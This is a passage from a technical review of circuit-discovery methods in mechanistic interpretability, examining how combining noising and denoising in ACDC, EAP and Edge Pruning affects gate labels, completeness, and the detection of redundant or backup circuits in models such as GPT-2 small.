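Chen and colleagues use a small graph to show what these labels mean for a circuit. Four inputs, A₁ to A₄, feed two intermediate components. B₁ is A₁ AND A₂, and B₂ is A₃ OR A₄. A final component, C, adds B₁ and B₂ and passes the sum to the output. On the clean prompt every input is 1, so C is 2.

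A faithful circuit needs five of the six edges into B₁, B₂ and C. Without A₃ → B₂, the circuit still outputs 2 because A₄ keeps B₂ on, but without A₁ → B₁ it outputs only 1.

Completeness also requires five edges, but not the same five. If the circuit omits A₁ → B₁, removing the circuit still takes away A₂, which is enough to switch off B₁. If the circuit instead omits A₃ → B₂, that edge survives the removal and keeps B₂ on. A circuit that meets both criteria needs all six edges.

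The completeness argument holds only for each gate considered by itself. Removing the whole circuit also cuts B₁ → C and B₂ → C, which reduces C to 0 regardless of the four edges below. ACDC's circuit for the two-chain network passed the removal test for the same reason. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output, but B₁ and B₂ do not.

### Adding denoising to three search methods

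To find one circuit that contains all three kinds of edge, Chen and colleagues minimise the sum of two distances, subject to a limit on the circuit's size:

- the distance between the model's clean output and its output with clean values inside the circuit and corrupted values outside
- the distance between the model's corrupted output and its output with corrupted values inside the circuit and clean values outside

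The first distance measures faithfulness. The second is small if corrupting the circuit alone makes the model fail as it does on the corrupted prompt. This second condition is close to the quicker completeness test, so the combined method should do well on that test.

The combined version of ACDC deletes an edge only if its noising and denoising effects add up to less than the threshold τ. At an OR gate with two inputs, noising the first edge changes nothing, but denoising it turns the output on, so ACDC keeps the edge. Testing the second edge gives the same result because the first is still in place. ACDC therefore keeps both inputs, whichever it tests first. It also keeps both inputs to an AND gate, where noising either one changes the output.

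For edge attribution patching (EAP), Chen and colleagues add the gradient scores from the clean and corrupted runs. In the toy gates from the section on greedy search, the derivatives at the clean and corrupted ends add up to 1 for all three gates, so every edge gets a combined score of size 1. The combined score has an advantage over integrated gradients, which give each input to an n-input OR gate a score of only 1/n. It stays at 1 because restoring any one input from the fully corrupted state has the full effect.

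For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues train one set of masks by noising and another by denoising, then average them, because the two halves of the combined objective can pull the masks in different directions if optimised together. At an ideal OR gate, noising gives masks of 1 and 0 while denoising gives 1 and 1, so the averages are 1 and 0.5. An AND gate also ends up with one mask at 0.5, while additive edges stay at 1. If the circuit has room for only some of these edges, the second input to each OR gate is among the first to be dropped.

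Searching in both directions at most doubles the computation.

### One OR input gets the wrong label

The combined search can recover both OR inputs, but the labels come from comparing separate noising and denoising circuits. Greedy noising keeps one OR input and denoising keeps both, so the input that noising keeps is in both circuits, and the rule labels it additive.

The toy graph shows how much this matters. Suppose ACDC tests A₁ before A₂ and A₃ before A₄:

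| Edge | True gate | Kept by noising | Kept by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ → B₁ | AND | Yes | No | AND |
| A₂ → B₁ | AND | Yes | Yes | Additive |
| A₃ → B₂ | OR | No | Yes | OR |
| A₄ → B₂ | OR | Yes | Yes | Additive |
| B₁ → C | Additive | Yes | Yes | Additive |
| B₂ → C | Additive | Yes | Yes | Additive |

The rule labels four edges as additive when only two are. Edge Pruning has the same problem because its noising masks also keep one OR input. EAP does not, because its noising scores miss both OR inputs and its denoising scores miss both AND inputs. The rule is therefore exact for the ideal gates only with EAP, which is the weakest method when used in a single direction.

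Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that greedy noising keeps one OR edge, but they describe no correction for the labels in their implementation. A simple correction for ACDC would be to record the noising and denoising effects separately during the combined search, since adding them together loses the distinction. Both OR inputs would then show an effect only under denoising, because the search never deletes either of them.

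The method would classify the redundant pair from earlier sections, a primary component A and its dormant backup B, as a single additive input. Noising the edge from A to the output destroys the behaviour, because cutting that edge does not activate B. Denoising the same edge restores the behaviour, so the rule labels it additive. B sends 0 to the output on both prompts, so neither search keeps B's edge.

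### Assuming that the two circuits are the same size

The labels also depend on where each search stops. Suppose a network has 20 AND edges, 20 OR edges and 60 additive edges. A perfect search in either direction would return 80 edges. If the denoising search stops at 50 and leaves out 30 additive edges, those edges appear only in the noising circuit. The rule then labels 50 edges as AND, 30 of them wrongly. Chen and colleagues call this granularity misalignment, and they avoid it by giving the two circuits roughly equal numbers of edges.

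The rule labels an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, and OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit. If the two circuits are the same size, the rule always labels as many edges AND as OR, so it would mislabel edges in a model with many more OR edges than AND edges.

To check the assumption, Chen and colleagues devised a misalignment score for each gate type. The AND score first measures the effect of removing a second edge into the same component after removing a first. This effect is small in a real AND gate, because the first removal has already broken the gate, but removing a second additive edge would do further damage. The score then subtracts the same measurement taken after removing a random part of the AND set. A high score suggests that the set contains additive edges. The OR score similarly compares the effects of removing one edge and two edges.

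They fixed the noising circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The AND score was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and the OR score was high when it was much larger. Across three search methods and three tasks, the best ratio of noising to denoising edges was between 1.03 and 1.12, which they rounded to 1 for all their experiments.

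This supports choosing similar sizes, but it cannot detect the labelling error described above. In the toy graph, both searches keep five edges, yet two labels are wrong. Both are in the additive set, which neither score covers.

### Removing one edge or two

Chen and colleagues tested the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges of the same type from the same receiving component, with 30 repetitions for each component. They measured the component's remaining effect on the output using KL divergence. An example of each gate from the IOI task gave these values:

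| Label | Both edges kept | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 |

If the lost effect counts as damage, the interactions are −0.44 for the AND pair, +0.26 for the OR pair and +0.03 for the additive pair. These are close to the values for ideal gates.

The agreement is partly expected, because the rule selects edges for much the same properties that the test measures. It labels an edge OR only if removing that edge alone had little effect and restoring it alone had a large effect. The test adds evidence that two such edges can substitute for each other at the same component. However, KL divergence ignores the direction of a change, so two additive edges that partly oppose each other could produce numbers similar to those of the OR pair.

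### Damage after removing the circuit

The main experiments used IOI, Greater-Than and a task in which the model must choose the right reflexive pronoun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". Chen and colleagues built circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges, removed each one from the model and measured what remained. A more complete circuit should leave lower accuracy. These are some of the results for IOI:

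| Edges removed | Method | Accuracy after noising circuit | After denoising circuit | After combined circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ACDC | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 100 | EAP | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 100 | Edge Pruning | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | ACDC | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
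| 5,000 | EAP | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | Edge Pruning | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In every row, removing a combined circuit does more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. EAP improves most, as expected if its noising scores miss whole OR gates. But denoising alone provides most of the improvement. For example, with 1,000 edges, removing EAP's combined circuit lowers accuracy by 0.13 more than removing its noising circuit, and denoising alone accounts for 0.10 of this.

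The combined method also did better on Wang and colleagues' original completeness test. Over 30 random sets of two to five components, the gap between circuit and model averaged 0.3 for the combined method and 1.2 to 1.6 for the three noising methods. Chen and colleagues give this test little weight because its results vary widely between samples. The test is also more lenient with random sets, since the published IOI circuit did well on them but badly on sets chosen by greedy search.

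Chen and colleagues also removed circuits for producing harmful responses. The share of responses in a dataset that the model reproduced fell from 92.7% to 29.2% after removing an EAP circuit, 31.4% after removing an Edge Pruning circuit and 13.2% after removing a circuit from the combined method. They did not report how well the model performed on harmless requests after the removals, so some of the combined method's larger drop could be general damage to the model.

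### Stability and faithfulness

Adding denoising also makes circuits more consistent. The section on greedy search gave the IOI results from comparing 30 circuits built with different random seeds, and the other two tasks show the same pattern. At 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed (their Hamming distance) fell by these amounts:

| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
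|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| Greater-Than | 23.6 | 4.4 | 97.5 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 19.7 | 5.7 | 108.2 |

The size of the benefit is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues report only the reductions in distance, not the distances. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each can differ by up to 2,000 edges, so a reduction of 22 could be most of ACDC's instability or a small part of it.

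In their preprint, Chen and colleagues conceded that the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful than noising circuits. They wrote that this made it hard to show directly that the combined circuits were better, and that their contribution was mainly theoretical. The published version omits this passage.

EAP is the exception (see the section on greedy search). Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful than those from noising alone or from the combined method. The combined method therefore keeps roughly the faithfulness of noising while gaining the completeness of denoising.

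### What the gates connect

Chen and colleagues also compared the gates ACDC found on IOI with the roles earlier researchers assigned to the heads. Edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles, such as duplicate token heads and previous token heads feeding an induction head. Additive gates drew more on MLP layers and tended to span more layers, while OR gates usually connected nearby layers.

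This fits the idea that OR inputs are interchangeable, and it is more independent evidence than the removal test because the roles come from a separate study. But it covers only one task and one search method. The three name movers also reach the output through an additive gate, even though GPT-2 small has backups for them. Edge removal would be expected to produce this result, because it lets the backups keep receiving the name movers' normal output.

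The counts of each gate type are less informative because they depend heavily on the search method as well as the model. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning labelled 605 edges additive, while ACDC's circuit had at most 429 edges of any one gate type. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Edge Pruning favouring edges with large individual effects.

Later papers by some of the same researchers use these labels. *CLUE* (2025) uses them to make models unlearn information. *Navigating by Old Maps* uses them to measure conflicts between tasks in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. It translates each task's circuit into logical clauses, and a solver finds the smallest number of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. If one task requires an edge and another requires its removal, an OR alternative can resolve the conflict. The circuits come from Edge Pruning, so an OR edge wrongly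 labelled additive could make a harmless overlap look like a conflict.

### How well real components fit the labels

The rule turns two continuous measurements into one of three labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.30, and an edge has an effect of 0.31 under noising and 0.29 under denoising. The rule labels it an AND edge, although the two effects are almost equal. Reporting the difference between the effects, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call INT, would preserve more information.

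The choice of corrupted prompt can also change a head's label. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads on IOI using corrupted prompts with three new names. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising. Applying the set rule to those two lists would label the other eight as AND.

Chen and colleagues instead changed only the repeated name, so both "Mary" and "John" remained in the corrupted prompt. They found OR edges from induction heads. The results probably differ partly because restoring a signal about repetition can help the model choose "Mary" only if "Mary" is still in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also measured edges, while the other study measured heads.

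Other kinds of gate fit none of the labels. In the three-input XOR gate from the previous section, noising any one input turns the output off and denoising any one turns it on. Both searches find all three inputs, so the rule labels them additive. But noising two inputs leaves the output at 1, which no additive gate with three equal inputs would do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot identify XOR gates, but argue that the three labels are sufficient because they cover every edge in the two circuits. The labels would cover every edge whatever gates the model contained, because each edge is in one circuit, the other or both.

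Another approach scores sets of components without deciding in advance which kinds of gate to look for. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that repeatedly draws sets of attention heads, patches each set and learns which heads belong to the sets with the largest effects. Starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them worked better than training on single heads throughout, as one would expect if some effects appear only when several heads are missing.

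They found that noising alone did at least as well as either of two combinations of noising and denoising on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One combination added the two effects, and the other used approximately the smaller of the two. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because noising a whole set can remove both inputs to an OR gate at once, which makes denoising less necessary. Noising a whole set can also expose a dormant backup if the set contains both the backup and the component it replaces.

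However, the practical gain was small. With one fixed configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65 on a measure of the damage caused by removing small circuits, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by noising them one at a time.

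## Searching again after excluding the first circuit

A search that returns only one chain of a redundant pair may return the other if the researcher changes the order in which the search deletes edges, deletes the first circuit and searches what remains, or penalises new circuits for reusing edges from earlier ones. These approaches give different results on the two-chain network from the section on greedy search, in which either of two three-edge chains can turn on an OR gate and a seventh edge carries the result to the output.

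### Changing the deletion order

Greedy deletion keeps whichever chain it doesn't break first, so several random orders will almost certainly produce both. What the researcher learns then depends on how they combine the runs:

| Rule for combining runs | Result once both chains have appeared |
|---|---|
| Keep edges found in any run | All seven edges |
| Keep edges found in most runs | The chain that appeared more often, and OR → output |
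| Keep edges found in every run | OR → output only |
| Keep the smallest circuit | One chain and OR → output |

Only the first rule preserves both chains, but the combined circuit doesn't show that they are alternatives. This is clear from the separate runs, where the edges of each chain always appear together and never with edges from the other.

*LAWFUL*, which studies an 18-component transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of body movement, applies the last rule to its eight random pruning orders at each of several thresholds. If the search finds a shorter circuit, the rule discards any longer backup, however many of the orders found it. For example, suppose one of the two chains had two edges instead of three. Eight random orders would find both chains about 98% of the time, and the rule would then always return the shorter one.

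*LAWFUL* suggests that some attention heads that focus on the earliest moments of a recording may be redundant. One of them, head 6, is in every circuit, while head 2 enters only at the strictest threshold. Counting how many of the eight orders kept each head can't test this redundancy, because each pruning stage of the algorithm can delete only newly added components, and head 6 was already permanent when head 2 entered the final circuit.

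*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends the second rule, keeping only the edges found in most runs, as a way to find stable structure. It used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the input words were. The circuits had different edges, but edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others. The rule is reasonable for finding a core that works, but it would remove whichever of two alternatives was found less often.

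In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of search order by repeatedly running ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small, keeping the threshold fixed but shuffling the order of the heads within each layer (this Chen is not the one who combined noising and denoising). The circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. Some of this variation may come from OR gates, but weak edges close to the threshold could also produce it. Reordering also cannot reveal a dormant backup, for the reason given in the section on greedy search.

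### Deleting the first circuit

Suppose the first search returned the three edges of the a chain and the edge OR → output. If the researcher deletes all four, the b chain can no longer reach the output, and a second search finds nothing. If the researcher deletes only the three a edges, the gate depends entirely on the b chain, so the second search finds that chain. Integrated gradients would find it too, scoring each b edge 1 instead of the earlier 0.5.

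In a real model, the researcher doesn't know in advance which edges two pathways share. One solution is to rerun the search several times, deleting a different edge of the first circuit each time. In this network, three of the four reruns would return the b chain.

Deletion can also expose the dormant backup B from earlier sections, but only if it changes the signal B receives from the primary component A. Deleting input → A turns A off, so B rises to 1 and a second search finds B. Deleting A → output leaves the signal from A to B unchanged, so B stays dormant.

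### Reruns that found almost nothing

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tried this approach on four models. The task was to continue phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The score was the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of over 400 nouns for things.

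The researchers ranked the connections between components with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the corrupted and clean scores. They then deleted this circuit, reran EAP-IG and recorded the best result from any size of circuit they tried. They repeated the experiment after deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections. The last three columns show how much of the behaviour remained:

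| Model | Connections in first circuit | Best new circuit, first circuit deleted | Best new circuit, top 20 deleted | Whole remaining network, top 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.02% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.007% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.003% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The first circuits had restored 86% to 92%, so the reruns found no strong backup in any model. The researchers acknowledge that a backup might still exist but show up only with a different metric, different prompts or a much larger set of edges.

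A gradient-based rerun could miss a backup of this last kind because it scores edges individually and keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose a backup consists of 1,000 separate three-edge routes that each supply a thousandth of the behaviour. All 3,000 edges have tiny scores, so noise largely determines their order. If the new circuit includes a random tenth of them, its chance of containing all three edges of a given route is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. It would therefore restore about 0.1% of the behaviour, although the full backup would restore all of it.

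More accurate gradients would not solve this problem, because an accurate estimate of a tiny effect is still tiny. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a curvature correction to the least reliable estimates, which reduced the median error by 10% to 30% in three models.

The last column of the table is better evidence against a diffuse backup. That test removed only the top 20 connections, so a backup spread over thousands of connections could still have contributed in full, yet no more than 5.6% of the behaviour survived. Deleting 20 connections doesn't normally do so much damage, since the most harmful of the other sets of 20 that the researchers tried still left 58% of the behaviour.

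A shared connection could still explain the result. The first MLP layer was among the most important components in all four models, and its connection from the input ranked near the top. If several later pathways depend on that layer, cutting this connection disables them all, just as deleting OR → output disables both chains. The reruns are therefore good evidence against a second route that avoids the top connections, but weak evidence about redundancy among later components. Repeating the reruns with the connection from the input to the first MLP layer left intact would test for that redundancy.

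### Penalising overlap

The main method in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* doesn't require the researcher to decide which edges to delete. It extends DiscoGP, a learned-mask method that trains a circuit to perform the task alone, with every other edge set to zero. Training minimises

task error + λₛ × size + λ꜀ × incompleteness + λₒ × overlap

Incompleteness is high if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The overlap term is

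overlap = (1/|E|) × sum of σ(lₑ) over edges in earlier circuits

where |E| is the number of edges in the model, lₑ is the trainable number that controls edge e, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The value is higher the more likely the new circuit is to keep that edge.

In the two-chain network, suppose a wrong output adds 1 to the loss, each kept edge adds λ, and each reused edge adds a further μ. If the first run kept the a chain, keeping it again gives a loss of 4λ + 4μ. The b chain gives only 4λ + μ, because it reuses just OR → output. The second run should therefore find the b chain for any positive μ, provided 4λ + μ is less than 1. If 4λ + μ exceeds 1, an empty circuit has the lowest loss and the search misses the b chain.

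Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each of nine tasks, with and without the penalty. Without it, only the random starting values and sampling varied between runs. For IOI, the results were:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy of the circuit alone | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Average accuracy of the model without the circuit | 45.6% | 45.9% |
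| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

The circuits are small and accurate, and removing any of them lowers the model's accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. The penalty makes the circuits more varied with almost no loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues highlight two circuits found with the penalty, A and B, that overlap by 4.1%, measured as shared edges divided by edges in either circuit. A pair found without the penalty overlaps by 18.5%. This comparison exaggerates the penalty's effect, because the 4.1% pair was the least similar they found, while the 18.5% pair was the first two runs. The first two runs with the penalty overlap by 12.9%. The small number of edges common to all 20 circuits can also mislead, since an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

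The two circuits in the 4.1% pair share 64% of their components, so they differ mainly in how they connect the same heads and MLP layers. Part of the variety arises because the circuits only have to choose the right name. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6.4% when they trained it only to choose the right name.

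### When an alternative circuit is a backup

Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits differ from the backups found in earlier work because the alternatives are already active in the normal model. Running a circuit alone cannot show that it is active in the normal model, since even the dormant backup B does the task perfectly when run alone with A set to zero.

A circuit that works alone may also be unable to replace anything. Hadad and colleagues give an example that shows why, although they use it to explain minimality. Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

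- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

Identical outputs cancel in pairs, so the network's result is x₂. Component v₁ gives the same result alone, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. These are two perfect circuits with no parts in common, but removing them from the full network gives:

| Removed | Result | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x₂ | Yes |
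| v₁ | 0 | No |
| v₂ and v₄ | 0 | No |
| v₁, v₂ and v₄ | x₂ | Yes |

Two inputs to an OR gate would show the opposite pattern, in which the network still works after either one is removed but fails when both are. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ works alone only because isolating it also removes v₃ and v₅, which normally cancel its effect.

Something similar may explain the smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found for IOI. It has three edges, input → MLP 0 → L10H7 → output, and picks the right name 86.7% of the time. L10H7 is the negative head from the section on backup heads, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The circuit keeps the input that determines what this head writes but drops the inputs that determine where it attends. Without those inputs, the head probably spreads its attention across the sentence and so suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which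 appears once. If so, the circuit succeeds by using the head in a way the intact model does not.

Removing any one of these three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is a large positive interaction, but the edges are not simple alternatives, because they lie on a single path and cutting any one of them would break it. An accuracy of 31% also means the damaged model usually chooses the wrong name, which the loss of a backup alone would not explain.

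A researcher could test whether A and B can replace each other with a joint knockout that leaves their 96 shared edges in place. One run would remove the 1,062 edges found only in A, another the 1,193 found only in B, and a third both groups, using the metric and random controls described in the section on joint knockouts. If the circuits are backups for each other, removing either group alone should do little damage, and removing both should do far more than the two separate effects added together.

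The published results don't show this pattern. Removing all of A, including the shared edges, lowered accuracy to 46.2%, and removing all of B lowered it to 45.8%. Either both circuits depend on the shared edges, or neither can take over from the other. The training objective also makes the search less likely to find two fully separate backups, because it penalises any circuit whose removal leaves the model able to do the task.

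Removing fewer edges might be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set of parts whose removal breaks every faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one part from each. If A and B were the only faithful circuits, removing one essential edge from each would stop the behaviour, with less risk of general damage than removing over 2,000 edges. The proof assumes that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which is not true of the XOR network.

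If the joint knockout shows that B can replace A, the researcher still needs to find out whether B was dormant. Gong and colleagues require a dormant backup to respond when the primary components fail and to cause the resulting recovery. The recording and freezing tests from earlier sections can check both conditions. A saturated input would fail both tests even though it is a working backup.
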